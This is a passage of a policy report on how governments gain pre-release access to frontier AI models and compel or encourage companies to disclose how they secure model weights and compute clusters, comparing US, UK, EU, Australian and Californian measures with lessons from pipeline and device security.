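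The executive order's history is some evidence of industry influence. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but delayed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser (The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*, which interprets the cut to 30 days as a compromise between factions in the administration. Bessent told senators that the only change was a shorter deadline for setting up the clearinghouse. Company objections probably weakened the order, but this is ordinary lobbying and does not show that industry has captured the officials who run the tests.

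Taxpayers may also reasonably ask why they should help protect model weights that earn money for a private company. The best answer is for the government to pay only for protection beyond what the company needs for its own business, and to require something in return, such as access for inspectors or results that other operators can use. It is hard to tell which protection is extra when only the company knows what it would have spent anyway.

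Governments can also abuse a partnership. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the move "Orwellian", Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic was still letting CAISI test its models at the time. Later that year, the administration used export controls to temporarily restrict Anthropic's newest models. NSPM-11 then directed national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of these policies is that no supplier should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system the military depends on. A company in that position might hesitate to tell the NSA about a security weakness, because another part of the government could use the information against it.

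Governments and companies depend on each other, which limits how much pressure either can put on the other. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos during the dispute, and NSPM-11 allows temporary waivers for such cases, as Breaking Defense pointed out.

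### The 2026 dispute over UK access

The UK's pre-release access to AI models proved fragile on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without letting AISI test it first. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

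Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). An American official said the government wanted to protect US systems before sharing the models with partners (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). That is a sensible precaution for a model that can find flaws in widely used software, but ITPro reported that UK officials quoted by the Financial Times saw a wider protectionist shift.

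On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI could test the latest models before release after all. It was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Narayan did not name every model included (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan had lobbied for the change and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

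The episode supports the objection about goodwill. AISI had money, skilled staff and good relations with both companies, but lost access to at least one important model because of a decision in Washington. An agreement between a government and a company offers little protection when a more powerful government objects. Trust helped the UK regain access in about six weeks without any legal power to demand it, but a test that depends on ministers' lobbying is an unreliable basis for safety policy.

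The UK would have less trouble with data centres on its own territory, because Parliament can set rules for any company that operates there. But the country has no major AI developer, so many of the model weights it worries about are probably stored abroad. For the clusters that hold those weights, it needs the cooperation of the company, the host government or both.

### CAISI's limited staff

CAISI's experience shows that a government office needs enough resources to use the access companies give it. Its budget has stayed at $10 million for three years, while the number of companies with testing agreements has grown from two to five. Even if CAISI spent its whole budget on these agreements, it would have only $2 million per company. A House bill would raise the budget to $20 million, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year.

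AISI's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts AISI's funding at about eight times CAISI's.

CAISI has problems besides money. In April the White House removed Collin Burns as director, four days into the job, after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced Burns and announced a departure in July, leaving the head of NIST to run the centre as well. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the newest agreements from its website, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials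 told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften its findings, while others hope the connection will bring it more money and attention.

CAISI also had little influence when its work mattered most. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government's export controls took the model offline, but Transformer reports that the president's advisers and business leaders had much more say in the decision. This lack of influence is a different problem from capture by companies. OpenAI was not preventing CAISI from publishing, and had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, perhaps because it values the tests or because it prefers a tester it knows to an unfamiliar regulator.

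The government would need to hire people with different skills for such an office to examine clusters as well. An expert on how models answer dangerous questions may know little about accelerator firmware or spies among a data centre's staff. The NSA has more of those skills, but companies in a dispute with the Pentagon may be wary of inviting it in. A research programme aimed at SL5 would also need at least five years of steady support, and CAISI had three heads in 2026 alone.

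## Compulsory reporting compared with voluntary disclosure

Anthropic could leave the UK out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 because the agreement between them was voluntary. Governments now have several legal powers to demand information from AI companies and penalize those that refuse. But lawmakers wrote most of these powers for other purposes, and none gives officials a full picture of how well a cluster protects model weights.

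| Measure | Trigger | Security facts it can produce | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or owning a cluster capable of 10²⁰ a second | Protection of training and weights; size and location of clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department proposal (2024) | Nearly the same | The same, with quarterly updates | Not in force |
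| EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Whatever officials need to check compliance, including on cybersecurity | In force, with fines available since August 2026 |
| Australia's critical infrastructure law | Storing or processing data for governments or critical infrastructure | Ownership, incidents, yearly risk report | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A published account of how large developers protect weights | In force |
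| Section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 | Selling or hosting AI for the Pentagon | Depends on a framework still to come | Law, with no deadline for the framework |
| American AI Security Act | Releasing a powerful model | Little, since it covers what models can do | Introduced in November 2026 |

### The American reporting duty of 2023

For about a year, the US had a reporting duty aimed directly at AI compute. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from two groups (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing very powerful models, or showing an intent to, had to report the physical and cyber protections around their training, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the models did in tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster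 had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also applied to clusters that sat in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips doing 16-bit arithmetic. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days, but a real training run would take about a month because it is much less efficient.

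A cloud company that developed no models had to report its cluster's location, but the order did not require it to describe the cluster's defences. The developer renting the machines had to describe how it protected its model weights, even though many of the relevant defences belonged to the cloud company.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It could move this fast because it used an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also lets officials inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The same law normally forbids officials from publishing what they collect, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government learned anything new from the survey.

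### The 2024 proposal

In September 2024 BIS proposed to turn the survey into a regular duty. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes a quarterly cycle:

1. A company emails BIS if it is training a model or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or plans to within six months.
2. BIS sends questions, including on physical and cyber security, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. BIS can return an incomplete answer, which the company must correct within 14 days, or ask for clarification within seven.
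4. A company with nothing further to report must confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it can stop.

The follow-up questions are the best part of this design. A respondent to an open call can say that it takes security seriously without giving details. Under the proposal, an official could ask how many people have access to the weights and send back an answer that gave no number.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The estimate may be low, but even ten times as many hours would be a small expense for a company that can afford such a cluster.

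*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), submitted on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing thresholds to trigger reporting. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked for a voluntary channel through which employees and outsiders could also report, which would have let BIS check some of what companies told it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or to find training runs that a company has left out.

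Critics also raised a legal objection, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). They argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure supplies of critical materials, and that the order stretched it to cover future dangers from AI. BIS had already argued that the armed forces would depend on these models and so needed to know which ones were secure. The Act expressly allows studies of the industrial base, so BIS's case for collecting the information looks reasonable, but no court ruled on it.

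President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The reporting duty took 88 days to start and lasted less than 15 months, so officials could not collect the several years of comparable reports needed to show whether security was improving.

### The EU's information powers

The EU AI Act gives officials the most direct power now in force to ask how a company protects its weights. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company that puts the model on the market, called the provider, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will.

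Article 55 requires the provider to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the provider's documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand technical access to the model, including its source code.

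Companies have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission says it used the year between to receive information and hold technical discussions with providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The law firm adds that the AI Omnibus, which postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, did not change the date enforcement began. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

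The EU AI Act's standard of "adequate" cybersecurity is vague. A code of practice signed by most of the relevant providers makes it somewhat clearer by requiring them to state which attackers they mean to stop and to report serious breaches, such as the theft of model weights, within five days. But Articles 91 and 92 of the Act do not let officials enter a data centre, and they apply to the model's provider, not to a cloud company that only rents out the machines.

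The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus has now also given the office sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The same staff may have to do this extra work, much of which will concern how the systems behave.

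### Australia and California

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 has covered data storage and processing since Parliament widened it in 2021. The Act covers a data centre or cloud service if its provider knows that it mainly stores or processes data commercially for a government body, or that it holds important data for the operator of other critical infrastructure.

The responsible company must tell the government who owns and controls the asset, keep a risk management programme and report on it every year. It has 12 hours to report a cyber incident that significantly disrupts the service and 72 hours to report a less serious one, including one that affects only confidentiality. Officials can demand further information. If the home affairs minister declares a site a "system of national significance", officials can also order a vulnerability assessment and send their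 own staff to do it if the operator cannot.

Australia's powers are stronger than the EU's, since officials can end up testing the machines themselves. But they would normally not cover a cluster that a developer uses only to train its own models, because it has no outside customers. The government could therefore know a good deal about the cloud service that holds its tax records but nothing about a nearby data centre that holds unreleased model weights.

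California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever they keep the model. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the law dates from September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. They may redact details for security reasons if they explain why and keep the full version.

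California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied an unreleased model, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state until someone was hurt, which might happen years later or never.

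The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill proposed in Congress by Representative Nathaniel Moran, already takes the better approach. It would require developers to report unauthorised access to weights within seven days, even if no harm followed, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A company could file what it knew at first and add the rest later.

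### Section 1513 and the American AI Security Act

Section 1513 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 falls between a voluntary scheme and a general duty, because it binds only companies that choose to work for the Department of Defense. It requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework for the physical and cyber security of AI systems the department acquires, and then to put it into contracts. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) applies to any contractor that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system, including cloud companies, which the EU's articles do not cover.

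The framework must require security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would do. Its highest level must resemble the protection of the government's own national security systems. The Secretary must weigh the benefits of security against the harm of slowing AI development, which gives contractors a basis to argue for weaker requirements.

The law does not specify how much officials would learn. It requires the Pentagon to build on existing schemes such as its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, in which some contractors assess themselves, others hire an accredited assessor, and government staff assess those with the most sensitive work. If the most valuable models fell under government assessment, officials would gain first-hand evidence about some commercial AI systems.

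The framework may take a long time. The section sets no deadline for it and required only a progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026, which the Pentagon did not have to publish. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that the certification scheme began with the defence act for 2020 and became final in autumn 2025. A framework that took as long would arrive in the early 2030s.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would impose a general duty much sooner, but the duty mostly concerns AI models rather than the security of compute. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model before releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for dangerous abilities in hacking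 or in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, or if the government missed its deadline.

The bill would make mandatory the access that is voluntary under Executive Order 14409. But the reported terms do not call for the NSA to examine the servers that hold the model, and someone could steal the weights in the months before a review that takes place just before release. The bill went to two House committees and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

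Democrats won both chambers in November, and the next Congress may be more willing to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more incident reporting.

### Why companies might disclose without a law

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument for leaving disclosure to the market. Good companies have a reason to prove that they are good, and once they do, people become suspicious of any that stay silent.

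Suppose that AI companies' security scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Proving a score takes money and staff time worth 10 points to the company. Customers believe a proven score, and they assume that each company without one has the average score of all such companies.

At first nobody discloses, so customers credit every company with 50. A company that scores 90 can pay 10 to prove it and end up with 80 instead of 50. Every company above 60 also gains by disclosing, so it does. The silent companies now range from 0 to 60, and customers credit them with 30. Every company above 40 then gains by disclosing, which lowers the average of the silent companies to 20, and so on.

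The process stops at the score *t* where a company gains nothing from disclosing. A company that proves its score is left with *t* − 10, while one that stays silent gets the average score of the silent companies, *t*/2. These are equal when *t* is 20, so companies above 20 disclose and those below, whose scores average 10, stay silent.

Four fifths of companies have therefore disclosed their security without any law. This works well for a customer choosing a supplier, but less well for a government worried about theft, because the remaining fifth are the easiest to steal from and officials cannot tell a company that scores 19 from one that scores 0.

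The cutoff is always twice the cost of proof, up to the top of the scale. If the government paid for audits and cut the cost to 2, only companies below 4 would stay silent. If publishing a company's defences helped attackers and raised the total cost to 30, every company below 60 would stay silent. Officials could therefore learn much more through a private channel than from public disclosure, provided the channel did not leak.

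The most important assumption behind voluntary disclosure is that outsiders can verify what a company discloses. If any company can claim a high security score without proof, companies with weak security will make the same claim as those with strong security, and outsiders will learn nothing from it. AI security is close to that situation. Companies can show certificates under general standards, but those standards are poorly suited to AI clusters, and nobody issues an accepted certificate that a cluster meets SL3.

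The theory also assumes that companies know their own score, which they don't if an intruder has gone unnoticed for years, and that proof costs every company the same. Customers must also notice when a company doesn't disclose its score and draw the right conclusion. If they kept assuming that silent companies score 50, only companies scoring above 60 would disclose. Finally, customers must care about the same thing as the government, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has little reason to care who might steal its weights.

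The record of AI companies suggests that these assumptions often fail. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises the companies had made from 2023 onwards. For the promise to protect model weights, they looked for public evidence of cybersecurity practices for weights, an insider-threat detection programme, and limits on who could access the weights. The average score on this promise was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

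The score measures disclosure, and a company could have had excellent defences and published nothing about them. The companies had not promised to publish this information, the evidence stopped at the end of 2024, and some of the 16 do not mainly develop models. Still, even a company with good security apparently saw little to gain from proving it, and there was no obvious penalty for not publishing.

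*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed how they prevent unauthorised copying of their main model's weights. The two figures do not show a trend, because they cover different companies and come from different questions. The index prompted some companies to publish information for the first time. Asking companies directly and publicising their answers can evidently lead them to disclose more, even without any legal power to compel them.

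### Evidence from other sectors

Cyber security requirements for American pipelines moved from voluntary to compulsory in 2021. Before that, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued voluntary guidelines and asked operators to identify their own critical facilities. The Government Accountability Office found in 2018 that at least 34 of the 100 most critical pipeline systems had identified none. The guidelines were unclear about which facilities counted as critical, and TSA had too few staff to follow up with operators. Its pipeline security staff had shrunk from 14 to one in 2014 and recovered only to six.

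In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, and the company shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. Colonial had postponed a voluntary cybersecurity review by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Within three weeks of the attack, TSA ordered the operators of about 100 critical pipelines to report incidents within 12 hours, and to compare their practices with TSA's guidelines and report any gaps within 30 days. A second directive in July required specific protections.

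Coverage clearly improved because operators could no longer delay reporting. It is much harder to say whether pipelines became safer. TSA had no reliable count of earlier incidents to compare with later ones, and the Colonial attack would have frightened other operators into spending more on security even without a directive. The effect of the new duty is also hard to separate from that of the staff and attention TSA gained at the same time.

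In 2018 the UK government published a voluntary code for connected devices, such as cameras and smart speakers. One of its 13 guidelines was to give researchers a way to report security flaws. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that about 10% of manufacturers did so in 2018 and 27% in 2022. The share had risen further but was still below half in April 2024, when the law began to require this of anyone selling such products in the UK. The law also banned shared default passwords and required sellers to state how long security updates would last.

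The code may have helped, but the increase before 2024 does not isolate the effect of voluntary action, because ministers had said early on that they would legislate, an international standard followed in 2020, and other governments were planning their own rules. The later figures do not measure compliance with British law, since the surveys covered manufacturers worldwide. The surveys do show that after four years of encouragement, nearly three quarters of companies had not taken a step that costs little more than a web page and an inbox, and far less than protecting a cluster.

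Threat sharing is a clearer test of voluntary disclosure. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 removed much of the legal risk for US companies that shared indicators of an attack, but left participation voluntary. The Department of Homeland Security set up a free automated system for exchanging these indicators. In 2018, nearly 200 private organisations were receiving data from the system, but only six were sending any. The department's inspector general later found that participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of shared indicators had dropped by 93%.

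Much of the second drop occurred because one large federal contributor had stopped sending data. The figures also leave out what companies share through their own industry groups, and a million automatic indicators can be less useful than one informative phone call. Still, the gap between receiving and sending is what one would expect when everyone benefits but the sender does the work. Legal protection made sharing safer for companies but did not give them a reason to share.

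### What compulsion gains and loses

The main advantage of compulsory reporting is that it covers more operators. In the constructed example, a duty to report would bring in the silent fifth, and in the pipeline case it brought in operators that had put off a review. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, argues that developers cannot be persuaded to share near misses that could damage their reputation. The 2026 record of disclosed incidents supports this, since it includes few break-ins.

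A compulsory reporting duty applies only when its legal trigger is met. A developer just under a threshold does not have to report, and it may be able to stay below it by dividing a training run or distilling a larger model. A national law is also hard to apply to model weights on servers abroad, which matters more for the UK than for the US.

Compulsory reporting does less to make companies candid, because a company that faces a fine for a wrong answer will have its lawyers write the shortest accurate one. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined forms that companies fill in when they sell AI to public bodies. The companies wrote informatively about what the product was for but much less about how they had evaluated it. These forms were voluntary, but the paper warns that compulsory forms with open-ended questions may be no more informative.

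The wording of a question matters as much as the penalty attached to it. Under any legal regime, a company can answer "Describe your approach to insider threats" with an essay. "How many people can copy the weights without a second person's approval?" has a numerical answer, so a company that gives a false one is lying rather than being vague. Officials still need to talk with companies to learn what to ask, and those conversations probably go better without a threat of prosecution.

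Which approach is faster depends partly on whether the government already has the legal power to require reporting. The American survey took less than three months because that power already existed, and the first pipeline directive took three weeks. The UK's data centre duties needed a new Bill, which is still unfinished. A government without a suitable power can start a voluntary scheme while it waits for one.

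Reporting is relatively more expensive for small companies, since a compliance team costs much the same whatever the revenue. Thresholds mostly solve this problem. The BIS proposal would cover 15 companies, and SB 53 uses a $500 million revenue test. However, a small company with one valuable model may then have few duties. It is harder to exempt small companies from security requirements than from reporting, because their models can be just as attractive to thieves.

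Box-ticking is a greater danger for clusters than for most equipment, because existing standards were not written for them. If a form covers encryption and access logs but not firmware, an operator with badly outdated firmware can answer truthfully and still reassure officials. A company with limited staff may also spend its time on the items on the form instead of the problems its own engineers think are most urgent.

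Written rules also age quickly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that had continued from October 2023, a typical leading model three years later would have used 64 times as much, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more companies whose models were no longer exceptional. TSA had a similar problem with its July 2021 directive. Operators complained that some required measures did not suit industrial equipment, and a year later TSA replaced much of the directive with goals that each operator could meet in its own way.

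The most serious objection is that a central file of companies' weaknesses, like Gold Eagle's collection of software flaws, would attract attackers. American chemical plants had to give officials vulnerability assessments and site security plans, which CISA kept in an online system. Intruders got into that system in January 2024, the same month that BIS sent its AI survey. CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything but warned companies that their data might have been taken. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked commenters how to store it.

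### Ways to reduce the costs

The safest way for a government to limit what could be stolen from its database is to collect less. Regulators do this under CBEST, where banks remove technical details from their reports. Officials could also read the most detailed documents at the company's office and take away only their own conclusions. This requires more staff time and makes companies harder to compare, but anyone who broke into the government's files would find much less of use.

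Different readers can also receive different amounts of detail. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They were discussing models of AI risk, but the approach also suits clusters well. The public could learn how many companies reached a given level, a regulator could see which ones, and only security specialists would see how an attack had worked.

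Legal protection would make both compulsory and voluntary disclosure more honest. The same participants suggested a safe harbour for anyone who reports a danger before a fix exists, much as Gekker and colleagues did for good-faith reports. The protection should cover the act of reporting but not liability for the weakness, or a negligent company could escape liability by reporting the weakness just before a breach.

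The American information-sharing provisions of 2015 expired on 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June, would renew them, as ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports. It would also require developers to publish their security procedures and submit to audits by independent organisations under Commerce Department oversight. The audits would address the weakest point of both systems because someone other than the company would check its claims.

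A government can also introduce duties in stages, starting with the least burdensome. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) described this approach while the American duty was still in force. Companies would first tell the government about large training runs, data centres and the protections around them. As the risks grew, those protections would become stricter and more formal requirements. Operators of the largest data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on their chip use, and inspectors might later check the reports on site.

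Introducing requirements in stages lets officials use what they learn at each stage to plan the next. They could use a register of clusters to decide whom to question, and the answers to decide what to test. They could also drop a requirement that proved useless before anyone had built a data centre to meet it. A phased approach gives companies time to prepare as well, which many defence contractors failed to do for the Pentagon's certification scheme.

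A government that starts with a small requirement may never move beyond it. The American duty reached the second of Belfield's steps only in that companies had to describe their protections, and it ended before officials could turn those descriptions into a standard. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting the dates of the later stages in the original law and requiring a vote to cancel them. Officials would then have a fixed deadline for learning enough to write the rules, and companies would know that withholding information would not delay those rules.
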